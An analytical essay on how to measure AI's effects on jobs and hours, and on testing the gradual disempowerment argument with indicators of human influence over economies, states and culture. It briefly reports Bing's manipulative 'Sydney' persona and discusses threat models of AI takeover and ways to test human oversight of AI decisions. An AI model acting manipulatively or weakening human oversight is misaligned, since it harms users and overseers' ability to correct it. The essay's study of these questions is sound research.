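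For its period, this is stronger causal evidence than the American comparison, because it uses differences in actual adoption. But the surveys ended in 2024, before AI systems could complete long tasks on their own, and they covered people who already had jobs. Those people's pay and hours could stay the same even if there were fewer openings for newcomers.

### What employers advertise

Job advertisements should show a change in hiring plans even earlier than payrolls do. *Displacement or Complementarity?* (Chen, Srinivasan and Zakerinia, 2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, advertisements fell for routine roles and rose for analytical ones. A total that includes both could therefore fail to show the fall in routine roles.

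Revelio Labs repeats the Stanford design every month with job advertisements and online profiles. It finds that since late 2022, advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI have fallen relative to those for the least exposed, mainly at junior levels. It put the gap at 40 percent in July 2026 and at 29 percent in its September edition. Employers are unlikely to have changed their plans that much in two months, so a single month's figure is a poor guide. For six years, firms have also needed more advertisements to make each hire, which weakens the link between advertisements and jobs.

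The gap in actual employment is far smaller. The tracker's first edition, in July, showed that employment had grown about 4 percent less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed since ChatGPT's release, according to Revelio Labs' *Ben Zweig on CNBC*. That figure covers workers of all ages, so it fits reasonably well with the modest overall differences in the ADP records.

Headcount at firms that adopt AI grew by 27 percent more than at other firms, with a lead of 31 percent in senior roles and 6 percent in junior ones. These figures don't establish that AI caused the growth. Revelio counts a firm as an adopter when it advertises for people to integrate AI, so firms that are already hiring are more likely to be counted, and the adopters were growing faster even before they adopted AI. The difference between senior and junior roles is more informative because it arises within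 the same group of firms.

### How much change is normal?

Occupations grow and shrink all the time, so a decline in some of them is not remarkable in itself. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) measured this churn in the United States back to 1880 by adding up the size of the change in each occupation's share of employment, whether the share rose or fell.

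In an invented country, clerks fall from 30 to 24 percent of workers over a decade, carers rise from 50 to 56 percent, and salespeople stay at 20 percent. Churn is 6 + 6 + 0, or 12 percentage points, even if total employment hasn't changed.

By this measure, the years from 1990 to 2017 were calmer than any earlier period in the data, even though they included the spread of the internet. Earlier technologies such as steam power and electricity changed the mix of jobs far more, but over decades. Deming, Ong and Summers see signs that change has sped up since 2019. But after such a calm period, a return to the pace of the mid-twentieth century would feel unprecedented to anyone working today. A historically unusual change would have to affect many occupations at once and exceed the mid-century churn.

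The decline in the ADP records is far smaller than that. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of jobs in the dashboard's sample in 2022, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups, which makes 4.2 percent of all jobs. A gap of 21 percentage points in their growth amounts to about 0.9 percent of all jobs, and even if every missing job had moved to another occupation, churn would have risen by less than 2 points. Churn is a good check on claims that AI has already transformed the labour market, but it would be slow to show harm to one age group.

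### New work under old codes

ADP's records contain job titles, but these are of limited use for finding new work. Titles are missing for roughly 30 percent of the sample, and ADP converts the rest to occupation codes from 2010, so an "AI agent developer" gets a code that the government wrote twelve years before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave the tracking of new kinds of work to future research. Until someone does this, payroll data will give a lopsided picture, because payroll statistics record losses promptly and new activities late, as Esposito and Zhang (2026) write in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*.

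Most of the change in what people do at work may also not show up in occupation codes. Revelio Labs estimates that 90 percent of the past year's change in work activities took place within occupations. The exact share is uncertain because Revelio infers activities partly from job advertisements, but if it is even roughly right, nearly all of the studies above cover only the smaller part of the change.

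Payroll records, like counts of job titles, don't show who makes decisions, but they could give an early warning about one aspect of human agency. If the invented insurance company stopped hiring trainee claims handlers, its payroll would show this within a month or two, long before its experienced handlers retired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. People gain that knowledge by starting as juniors, and junior hiring has fallen.

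## A ratio of new hours to displaced hours

Payroll studies can detect lost work without detecting the new work that might replace it. Esposito and Zhang propose the net reinstatement ratio, which covers both. They work at micro1, a company that sells human work for AI training, so they have a commercial interest in one kind of new work they want statisticians to count. They have not calculated the ratio for AI, but they calculate a historical version and simulate how late records would distort it.

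### How the ratio works

The ratio is

*R* = paid hours in additional activities ÷ paid hours displaced by automation,

with both counted from the same base year. Above 1, the new activities use more paid hours than automation has removed. Hours are a better unit than jobs here, because a firm can cut hours without dismissing anyone and a lot of new work is part-time.

In the version of the invented insurance company that keeps all hundred staff, each works 1,800 hours a year. They used to spend 108,000 of their 180,000 hours deciding claims, and the AI system displaces all of those hours. The thirty auditors now spend 54,000 hours on work nobody did before, so *R* is 54,000 ÷ 108,000, or 0.5. Yet nobody works fewer hours, because the seventy handlers spend an extra 54,000 hours on documents and claimants. If those hours also count as "additional", *R* is 1. Esposito and Zhang suggest finding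 additional activities through job titles, task records and advertisements, which would probably leave out the extra document work. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't have to mean that people have less paid work in total.

The denominator is harder. Nobody can observe displaced hours directly, because they are the difference between the hours people worked and the hours they would have worked without the technology. Suppose translators in an invented country worked 100,000 paid hours a week in 2022 and 90,000 in 2026, and that AI created 12,000 hours of new work elsewhere. The ratio depends on what would have happened to translation anyway:

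| Translators' weekly hours in 2026 without AI | Hours displaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 95,000 | 5,000 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1.2 |
| 110,000 | 20,000 | 0.6 |

Every row uses the same payroll records. A researcher could estimate the missing hours by comparison with occupations that AI affects less, but the denominator would then be open to the same disputes about interest rates, remote work and education as the payroll studies. Displaced translators might also take jobs in the comparison occupations, which would make those occupations grow faster and exaggerate the estimated loss.

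### A historical version, 1990–2018

Esposito and Zhang tried the arithmetic on an earlier period, using Autor and colleagues' data on census job titles. They applied Lin's formula to 306 occupations and estimated that 32.4 million full-time-equivalent workers, about 20 percent of the 2018 total, held job titles added since 1990.

They then measured losses in two ways. The first adds up the declines in occupations that shrank, for a total of 11.1 million workers and a ratio of 2.92. The second compares each occupation with the size it would have reached if it had grown as fast as total employment. Those shortfalls total 29.6 million workers, for a ratio of 1.09.

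To see why the second figure for losses is so much larger, suppose total employment grows by 30 percent. An occupation that shrinks from 100,000 workers to 90,000 has lost 10,000 by the first definition and 40,000 by the second. One that grows from 100,000 to 120,000 has lost nothing by the first definition but 10,000 by the second.

Neither definition isolates automation, as Esposito and Zhang acknowledge. Imports, changing tastes and an ageing population also shrink occupations, and occupations would hardly all have grown at the same rate without computers. Under the second definition, shortfalls from average growth must add up to the same number as gains above it, so 29.6 million measures how much employment shifted between occupations. A ratio near 1 means that the number of people in new titles was about as large as that shift, not that new work made up for automation.

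The numerator is probably too high as well. For titles added since 1970, Lin's formula gives about 1.8 times as many people in new work as workers' own write-ins do. If the same correction applied here, the two ratios would fall from 2.92 and 1.09 to about 1.6 and 0.6. The correction is rough, but it would put the more cautious estimate well below 1.

### Why losses come first

Esposito and Zhang compare two hypothetical uses of the same AI system. An established software company uses it to answer support requests. The company already has customers, a queue of requests and a standard for a good answer, so it can cut the human time per answer almost as soon as the system works. An entrepreneur uses it to write the code for a new product. The code may be ready quickly, but she still has to find out whether anyone wants the product, make it reliable, get approvals and win customers. Until then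 she may do all the work herself, and her unpaid hours don't count in the ratio.

They put this into a mathematical model. A firm gives a task to AI when

cost of computing + (wage × hours of human checking) ≤ wage × hours to do the task by hand.

In the model, a task takes one hour by hand, and checking the AI's work takes 0.2 hours. At an invented hourly wage of $40, AI is worth using if the computing costs less than $32 per task. New products go through a development stage, which some never finish. Each product that reaches the market needs some paid hours to keep it running.

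The simulated improvement makes computing 50 percent more efficient and cuts part of the effort of starting a project by 25 percent. The table shows its effect on total paid hours.

| Efficiency gain arrives | Existing products can expand | Largest fall in paid hours | Hours recover after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenly | At once | 0.07% | 4 years |
| Suddenly | Gradually | 4.58% | 3 years |
| Over seven years | Gradually | 0.23% | 7 years |

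The first two rows differ only in how fast sales of existing products can grow. If the software company could find more customers the moment its costs fell, it would need its support staff to serve them, and total hours would barely dip. So the large fall in hours comes from slow growth at existing firms, and slow start-ups alone would not produce it.

AI may also shorten the wait for new products. *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that new ventures launched faster, and in greater numbers, in categories where founders used generative AI heavily. In the simulation, projects become cheaper to start but development doesn't become more productive, so the simulation could overstate the delay. But a product can launch years before it employs anyone.

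Whether paid hours end up higher or lower depends mostly on how people respond to being richer. Fifteen years after a sudden improvement, paid hours are 2.4 percent higher if extra income has no effect on how much people want to work, 0.3 percent higher in the main version, and 0.5 percent lower if the effect is strong. Lower hours are not a loss in this model, because people choose more leisure. But that conclusion relies on the assumption that a single household owns every firm and all the computing, so whoever loses paid hours also receives the profits. A support worker who owns no shares would lose the hours without receiving the profits. The model also assumes that checking an AI-assisted task always takes people a fifth of the time the task once took, however good the AI becomes. If checking became unnecessary, each new product would bring back fewer hours.

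### Old and new firms as computers spread

Esposito and Zhang use Census Bureau records of employers by age as evidence that new activity can replace lost work. Between 1982 and 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million payroll jobs a year. Existing firms lost an average of 0.96 million a year, after counting both their growth and their closures, so the net gain was about 1.8 million. By 1998, firms that had first hired people in 1978 or later held 42 percent of payroll jobs. Groups of new firms still had about 80 percent of their initial jobs after five years.

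These figures make new firms look slightly better than they are, because in its first year in the data a firm can only add jobs, and any later losses count against existing firms. The figures also don't show that computers caused the turnover. Restaurants and builders open and close in every decade, and the records start too late to show what twenty years without computers would have looked like.

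A comparison of 84 industries comes closer to measuring the effect of technology. Esposito and Zhang scored each industry by how closely automation patents matched its employees' work. The table shows the difference in employment associated with a score one standard deviation higher, as a percentage of the industry's 1978 employment. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
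| Firms that existed before 1977 | −4.95 (1.84) | −9.39 (6.57) |
| Firms that started in 1977 or later | +0.82 (1.28) | +5.94 (7.17) |

By 1982, older firms in the more exposed industries had clearly fallen behind and new firms had made up little of the difference, which is the predicted order. The estimated gain at new firms by 1998 is substantial, but its standard error is larger than the estimate itself, so the true gain could easily be zero or negative.

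The early loss is also less certain than it looks, because it was measured from 1982, when the United States was in a deep recession. When Esposito and Zhang measured changes from 1985 instead, the loss at older firms by 1998 was 4.19 points, with a standard error of 4.54. Giving every industry equal weight changes the estimate to a gain of 26 points, with a standard error of 35. The history is consistent with the theory, but also with a recession that hit automating industries hard and new firms that grew for other reasons.

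### New hours that reach the record late

Suppose a designer loses her job in March and starts taking on AI-related projects in April. Her lost job leaves the payroll figures almost immediately, but her new work may not enter them until a client hires her or she hires someone herself. Esposito and Zhang simulated this by adding a delay to new hours only, with lost hours still recorded at once. They used the version of the model in which the efficiency gain arrives over seven years:

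| Average delay in recording new hours | Largest apparent fall | Apparent recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None (the true path) | 0.23% | 6.9 years |
| 1 year | 0.60% | 7.7 years |
| 2 years | 0.84% | 9.3 years |
| 3 years | 0.99% | 11.7 years |

The true path of hours is the same in every row. With a three-year delay, the fall looks about four times as deep and the recovery seems to come nearly five years late.

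The ratio would be distorted in the same way. Suppose that each year AI displaces another 100 hours of work a week and creates another 100, so the true ratio is always 1. With an average delay of two years, of the kind used in the simulation, the measured ratio would be about 0.57 after four years and 0.80 after ten.

This is a useful warning about early figures, but people can also use it to excuse almost any bad result. Someone who believes that AI creates plenty of work can dismiss a ratio of 0.6 by saying that the remaining new hours haven't been recorded yet. Esposito and Zhang assumed the delays of one to three years and did not measure them. Even if three years is the right limit, and the seven-year path began with ChatGPT in November 2022, paid hours might not appear to recover until about 2034, which would be too late for the ratio to serve as a warning. Researchers could get an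 answer sooner by measuring the delay in a sample of new projects, from the first work on each project to its first paid employee.

### Payroll since ChatGPT

Esposito and Zhang repeated their industry comparison with Bureau of Labor Statistics data from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. In the typical industry, newly opened workplaces added jobs equal to 16.2 percent of the industry's 2019 employment, while existing workplaces lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of it. They then compared 72 industries to see whether those more exposed to language models had larger gains or losses.

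The data show no clear association between exposure scores and either job gains at new workplaces or job losses at existing ones. An exposure score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.24 points more gains and 1.09 points more losses, but both estimates had standard errors of about 1.9.

If AI's efficiency gains are spreading slowly, the model predicts a fall in paid hours of at most 0.23 percent, which this comparison is far too imprecise to detect. The data should look the same if AI has no effect on payroll, so the figures are no evidence for the theory, as Esposito and Zhang say. They are evidence against a sudden shock, since a 4.6 percent drop in total hours within a year should have been visible even during the recovery from the pandemic.

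Esposito and Zhang expect the first differences to appear within occupations and among new hires, before industry totals change. The decline in young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI fits this, but it would also fit a future in which the new work never appears.

### More firms, with fewer people in them

New firms should be one of the earliest signs of new activity, and several studies find more of them where AI is most useful. Marchesi and Tang compare American industries before and after ChatGPT in *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?* and find that firm formation rose more in industries where AI could help with more tasks. Esposito and Zhang report that a later version of that work found an increase of over 10 percent.

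Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, went further and looked at jobs. They ranked industries by how often people used Claude for the kinds of tasks their workers do, then compared the top and bottom halves before and after 2022. In the more exposed half:

- the number of new firms rose by about 20 percent more
- start-ups had about 25 percent fewer employees at the end of their first year
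- employment at firms less than two years old rose by 7.4 percent more, with no significant change at older firms.

The first two results are inconsistent with the third. If 20 percent more firms each employ 25 percent fewer people, total employment falls by 10 percent (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9). The mismatch probably arises because the count of firms covers the whole economy, while the figure for size comes from a database of start-ups, mostly in technology. The 7.4 percent figure comes from official employment records, which makes it the best of the three for judging whether new firms have created jobs.

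The increase still amounts to a small number of jobs. If firms that young employ 4 percent of an industry's workers (an invented but plausible share), a 7.4 percent increase adds only 0.3 percent to the industry's employment. That would be smaller than the margin of error in Esposito and Zhang's comparison, so the two findings don't contradict each other. The cause is also uncertain. Bena and colleagues measured Claude use in December 2024, so some tasks may have ranked highly because the new start-ups were already using Claude for them.

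*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai et al., 2025) compares small areas of China with more and less existing AI expertise, and attributes 6 percent of all new firms to generative AI. All of the increase came from small firms, while the number of large new firms fell. A count of registrations would therefore rise even if the additional small firms hired fewer people than the missing large ones would have.

A ratio close to 1 can also hide who gains and who loses. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that American start-ups whose work was more exposed to AI cut staff within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mainly in junior roles. New firms made up for the cuts, so total employment was unchanged, but more of it was in senior roles. The people who lost their jobs were unemployed for longer and moved to lower-paid work.

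### One-person businesses

The most common type of American business has no employees. The Census Bureau uses tax records to count these businesses and includes any with receipts of at least $1,000 a year, or $1 in construction, according to *Census Bureau Releases 2024 Nonemployer Statistics* (2026). There were 30.4 million in 2023. In 2024 the number rose by 5.1 percent, or 1.56 million, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs.

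Esposito and Zhang convert the new businesses into jobs by assuming that each has average receipts of $57,600. They divide the total receipts by average pay of $68,300, which gives the equivalent of about 1.3 million payroll jobs. They conclude that work outside payroll grew by more than payroll work did that year.

That conclusion depends heavily on the $57,600 figure. New businesses are often smaller than established ones, and receipts include money the owner spends on materials, rent or software. If the new businesses took in $20,000 each, the same calculation would give about 460,000 jobs, roughly half the payroll gain. Many owners also have an ordinary job, so a new business may add only a few hours of work a week.

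AI is only one possible reason for the increase. *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (Shoemaker, 2025) shows that nonemployer businesses were already increasing in number faster than employer businesses for most of the decade before ChatGPT. The faster growth in 2024 may be a change worth explaining, but the Census Bureau published that year's figures only in September 2026, a 21-month wait that is an example of the recording delay.

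### Freelancers and people who train AI

Freelance platforms produce data much faster. On November 10, 2026, OpenAI and Upwork, a large online market for freelance work, published a joint study, which OpenAI summarises in *Work at the Frontier*. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main figures. AI-related fixed-price projects had budgets about 52 percent higher than similar projects posted in the same month. Hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, but AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41 percent more hours in their first 90 days.

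Both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates freelance work, but the figures don't quite show that it does. They measure the size of each contract, while calculating the ratio requires total hours. A client who used to hire three freelancers for 100 hours each and now hires one for 141 would fit the finding while buying less than half as much work.

There is also evidence of losses on such platforms. INFORMS, the professional society that publishes the journal *Organization Science*, reports in *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* that the arrival of tools like ChatGPT reduced freelancers' jobs and earnings, most of all for the top performers. In the simulated delay, every lost hour is recorded at once, but a freelancer's lost hours may never appear in payroll figures, so payroll can understate displacement as well as new work. Adding freelance gains to the numerator without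 adding freelance losses to the denominator would inflate the ratio.

Training AI systems is probably the clearest case of work that AI has created, and *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) calls it the only clear example so far. Fortune (2026) describes contractors at Mercor, one of the largest companies in this market, who judge how well an AI system does small tasks such as drafting a legal brief. Almost all of this work is done off payroll.

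Esposito and Zhang cite a report that one such company pays about 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.46 billion a year. A ratio of hours should convert that sum using the contractors' own hourly pay, which can be far higher than the average worker's. At the $86 an hour that Mercor advertised as its average, the money would buy about 17 million hours a year, or 8,500 full-time jobs. At average American pay, it would cover some 21,000 jobs. Esposito and Zhang, who work in the industry, put the whole of it at tens of thousands of full-time jobs and call it small compared with payroll, which is a fair assessment.

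Some of these workers belong in both halves of the ratio. *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, a beSpacific post, introduces an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine into people who teach AI to do their former jobs. If AI displaces 30 hours a week of a lawyer's work and she then spends 30 hours a week correcting an AI system's legal briefs, her ratio is 1. If her corrections improve the system, they may later help displace other lawyers' hours, but her ratio doesn't count those hours.

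### Hours without authority

A ratio above 1 would show that people are still selling their time, but not whether they decide anything at work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors improving its models, and that several lost the work because they had used AI to do it. The combined judgements of such contractors can affect how a model treats everyone who uses it. A contractor who thinks the model is learning the wrong lesson can mark an answer down, but the company chooses which answers to collect and what to do with the marks.

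The hypothetical insurance company's thirty auditors add 54,000 hours to the numerator whether they overturn 3,600 decisions a year or 30. Distinguishing these cases would require a record of the decisions, including who could have stopped each one.

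## The gradual disempowerment argument as something to measure

The gradual disempowerment argument holds that people's work and influence are closely connected, so figures on hours and pay may be evidence about their influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they could not run without people's work, taxes, consent and attention. If AI supplies these instead, part of the reason for serving people goes away, even if every AI system does what its operators ask.

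### The premises

The argument has six main claims, given here in simplified form with a note on which are empirical:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees that they will. (Empirical, but it depends on what counts as serving people well.)
2. They do so for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and they rely on people's work and thinking. (Empirical, with mostly historical evidence.)
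3. If they come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and their results may drift away from what people want. (An empirical prediction.)
4. Where they already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. (An empirical prediction, which researchers could test now on a small scale.)
5. Losses of influence in one system cause losses in the others. (Empirical, part history and part prediction.)
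6. If all the systems drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe. (The first half is a prediction and the second is a value judgement.)

The argument depends on the condition in its third claim, that AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that technical progress will continue without interruption. That assumption looks more plausible than it did when the gradual disempowerment paper came out in January 2025, because AI has improved very quickly since then. But payroll records so far show weak hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI and little change for everyone else, which is far from replacement in almost every role.

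The step from the second claim to the third is also open to doubt. Even if people won their rights because states needed them, those rights might outlast the need.

### The economy, the state and culture

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and pay for work makes up about 60 percent. Most people get the money they spend by working, so companies have good reason to make what workers want to buy. If AI did the work, wages would no longer be the main way money reaches people, and companies would produce for whoever had the money. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push in this direction. A company that requires human approval for every investment may lose out to one that lets AI decide.

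People could lose influence in this way while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose output in a country doubles from 100 to 200 while total pay rises from 60 to 70, and everyone keeps their job and earns a sixth more. Employment and GDP figures would both look excellent, but workers' share of income would have fallen from 60 to 35 percent.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite historians and political scientists who think this is why many states extended schooling and political rights. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, so a government that wants to crush a protest has to find people willing to do it. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, said in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that life can only get so bad for people when they are needed.

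The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, whose governments are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison but says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both are rich countries whose citizens have little say over the government, so they are better examples of relative disempowerment than of destitution.

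Norway doesn't fit the argument neatly. Oil money pays for about a quarter of its government spending, according to *Gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, a blog post by another of the co-authors, and it is still a democracy. The post mentions a bestselling Norwegian book that blames the oil fund for slow productivity growth and high rates of sick leave, but these are not losses of political influence. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its government still needs taxpayers for much of the rest of its budget. It therefore shows that a state can come to depend less on its citizens without turning against them, but not what a state would do if it hardly needed them.

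The argument about culture starts with the dependence of ideas on people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful ideologies could become. AI can now write and pass on ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported on them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small and people did most of the copying, so this is only a weak example of culture spreading without people.

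Kulveit and colleagues think attempts to repair one system can weaken another. For example, a government might respond to falling wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People could still buy food, but they would rely on the state for that income, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

The fifth claim has decent historical support, but there are examples in both directions. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. Governments later restricted tobacco advertising and smoking in public, and attitudes changed too. Kulveit and colleagues accept that systems can influence each other for good or bad. Their prediction that AI will make the bad influence outweigh the good is much less certain than the fact that the systems influence each other.

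### From work to influence and back

New kinds of work are evidence that institutions still need people, so they count against the condition in the third claim. If thousands of employers start paying for a kind of work that did not exist before AI, AI has not replaced people in that work. A wage premium would be stronger evidence than a new job title alone.

Some of the need for human work may not last. For example, lawyers' corrections to AI briefs could make other lawyers less necessary. Researchers should therefore repeat any count of new work every year and list the work of training AI separately.

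The inference from work to influence is weaker. Before the American Civil War, the cotton economy of the South depended on enslaved people, who could not vote, own property or leave. Slaveholders used force to stop them from turning that dependence into influence. Being needed gives people influence mainly when they can withhold what others need from them. Strikes, resignations and refusals to carry out orders are therefore more relevant to the argument than the number of jobs. For example, if AI could keep a hospital running when its nurses walked out, the nurses would have lost influence even if the number of nursing jobs had not changed.

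People can also keep their jobs but lose influence, as the invented insurance company's auditors do when they approve nearly everything. Competition may produce many such jobs. *Who's in Charge* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI, whose work may reflect human values less well even though people are still employed.

People can also lose their jobs but keep their influence. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and can go to court. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a similar point about society as a whole, that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

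The example of retirement is reassuring about individuals who stop working, but less so about everyone stopping at once, because pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, many of whom are their children or expect to retire themselves. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that votes would keep their force if politicians relied on AI to write and explain the laws. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a future in which elections continue but representatives simply ratify what algorithms recommend. This is a scenario, not evidence, but employment figures could not detect it if it happened. Mass unemployment would be a reason to check whether votes and property rights still worked, but this would be worth checking even under full employment.

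### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues list three research questions about measurement: how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, where the tipping points are, and how to find out whether an intervention works. They also suggest indicators for each system. The table includes most of these indicators and adds governments' reliance on taxing work, which follows from the paper's argument about the state.

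| System | Indicator | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of income | It also falls for reasons unrelated to AI |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | Someone still owns the AI and receives the income |
| Economy | Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | A person may sign every decision without reading it |
| Economy | Money that AI systems spend unsupervised | Most of it could go on routine supplies |
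| State | Share of revenue from taxing work | It changes whenever tax law does |
| State | AI's role in courts, policy and security | It measures use, not control |
| State | Complexity of legislation | Laws were hard to read long before AI |
| State | Whether elections still change policy | Elections are rare and policies take years |
| Culture | Share of popular material made mainly by AI | People may have chosen and directed it |
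| Culture | Number and depth of relationships with AI | Close relationships need not change anyone's views |
| Links between systems | AI's part in lobbying | People also lobby on behalf of AI companies |

Labour's share of income is the easiest of these to obtain, but sources disagree even about its past. Kulveit and colleagues say it has stayed near 60 percent in the United States for over a century. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses a Bureau of Labor Statistics series in which it has fallen about 19 percent (not 19 percentage points) from its 1960 peak. The paper attributes the fall to globalisation and automation, and later to the rise of dominant firms. During the same decades, Black Americans in the South gained effective voting rights, so a falling labour share can coincide with a large gain in political influence. A further fall would need support from other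 indicators to count as a sign of disempowerment.

The share of government revenue that comes from taxing work is closer to the argument about states. Suppose a government collects $500 billion a year, $300 billion of it from taxes on pay. AI then reduces wages and creates large profits, so the government collects $250 billion from pay and $500 billion from AI companies. Its revenue has risen by half, but the share from work has fallen from 60 to 33 percent, and a general strike would threaten much less of its budget. Researchers should count sales taxes that people pay out of their wages as revenue from work, because otherwise a switch from income tax to sales tax would look like a loss of influence.

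Whether elections still change policy is harder to measure, but Duvenaud makes a prediction that researchers could check. He expects politicians to promise to protect jobs or keep humans in charge, and then find that competition prevents it, whichever party wins. Researchers could compare states or cities where a candidate who promised to limit automation narrowly won with those where one narrowly lost. These places should otherwise be similar, so a later difference in policy would probably be due to the vote. If that difference shrank from one decade to the next, voters would be losing influence over automation policy even though they still chose who governed.

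Lobbying shows how easily an indicator can miss what it is meant to measure. The co-author who wrote the roundup used to give lobbying by AI systems as an example of how economic power could turn into political power. In 2025 he found that people were already doing this without help from AI systems, as the AI industry put $100 million into political lobbying. An index that counted only lobbying by AI systems would have recorded none of that money.

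An official post can make an AI system seem more powerful than it is. In 2025, Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister. Diella had been a chatbot that helped people use online government services, and officials hoped it could gradually take on public procurement to reduce corruption. Its influence depends on who can change its instructions and overturn its choice of contractor.

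No single agency could compile all these figures. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2025) proposes a dashboard to track who gains from automation. Tax authorities, labour agencies and competition regulators would each publish part of it, with margins of error and separate results for different industries. A similar dashboard could track people's influence. The breakdown by industry would be especially useful, because a national average could stay steady while people lost all control of one important field.

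Tipping points need different evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes having little influence at a given time from losing it permanently, which happens only if there is also no realistic way to restore it. A threshold such as "labour's share below 30 percent" does not show whether influence could be restored. Trying to take back control would be more informative. For example, an airline with AI dispatchers could try running its whole network by hand one day a month.

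The question about interventions is probably the easiest to study now. If one country required a person to review every refused insurance claim and its neighbour did not, researchers could compare how often refusals were reversed in each. They would need to check what companies did as well as what the law required, since Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to find ways round any rule that costs them enough.

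### Why adoption figures are not enough

Several of the indicators above measure how much people use AI. The blog post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that such figures do not distinguish uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. If AI writes all of someone's code, that person may have lost control of the work or may be getting more of what they wanted. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales identifies the same gap in arguments about AI seizing power. These arguments often show that AI would become powerful without showing that people would become less so.

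The objection is right, and it applies to the exposure scores and records of Claude use in the payroll studies as well. The blog post suggests several remedies:

- Researchers could interview people who use AI in a given field, or ask them directly whether they feel less in control.
- They could use a mathematical definition of power, based on how many different outcomes a person is able to bring about.
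- They could test how well people predict what a system will do.
- They could send human overseers decisions that ought to be rejected and see whether they approve them anyway.

Each method makes up for a fault in another. In the post's example, an AI hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. A mathematical measure could rate that person as enormously powerful, since every outcome is one press away, but a prediction test would show that they had almost no power. The post also contrasts an artist who realises a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks the best result. Both end up with a picture they like and might report feeling in control, but asking them to describe the picture beforehand would show the difference.

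The most direct test is to send overseers bad decisions, as the invented insurance company could with its 200 deliberately wrong claim decisions. A commenter on the post warns that this works best for errors that are easy to specify in advance, and that organisations can fail to act even when their overseers do well. If the auditors caught 180 of the 200 errors but the legal department delayed every correction for fear of liability, the auditors would pass the test even though the claimants remained unpaid. The test should therefore follow each correction through to payment.

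### Ownership, loyal AI and time to respond

The most detailed criticism of the argument is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a reader who likes much of the paper. Its main economic objection is that people will still own things when their work is worth nothing. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. On this account, a few people would become extremely powerful and most would lose out, which would be bad but would not be the disempowerment of humanity.

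Duvenaud replies by citing the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings, similarly, went from holding great power to being figureheads. Neither example quite fits, because the aristocrats lost ground to other people, and English kings lost much of their power in open conflict, including a civil war that led to Charles I's execution. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep even a small share of the income forever.

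He is more convincing on how exposed the owners would be. Their property would be secure only while the state was willing to protect it, and people who live entirely on investments, unlike workers, have no wages to rebuild their savings if they lose them. Even if the objection is correct, it is little comfort to most people. If a thousand people owned every AI company in a country, humans would still own 100 percent of that capital, so a useful indicator would track what the typical household owns and whether that gives it any say in how companies behave.

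A separate objection is that if everyone had a truthful AI adviser that served their interests, it would warn them before they gave away too much control, and letting it make decisions might increase their control over the results. According to the notes, everyone being disempowered even though AI does what people want is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Duvenaud estimates a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, though that figure includes other dangers from AI. Both estimates are personal judgements, and the data sets in the earlier sections can't be used to determine which is closer to the truth.

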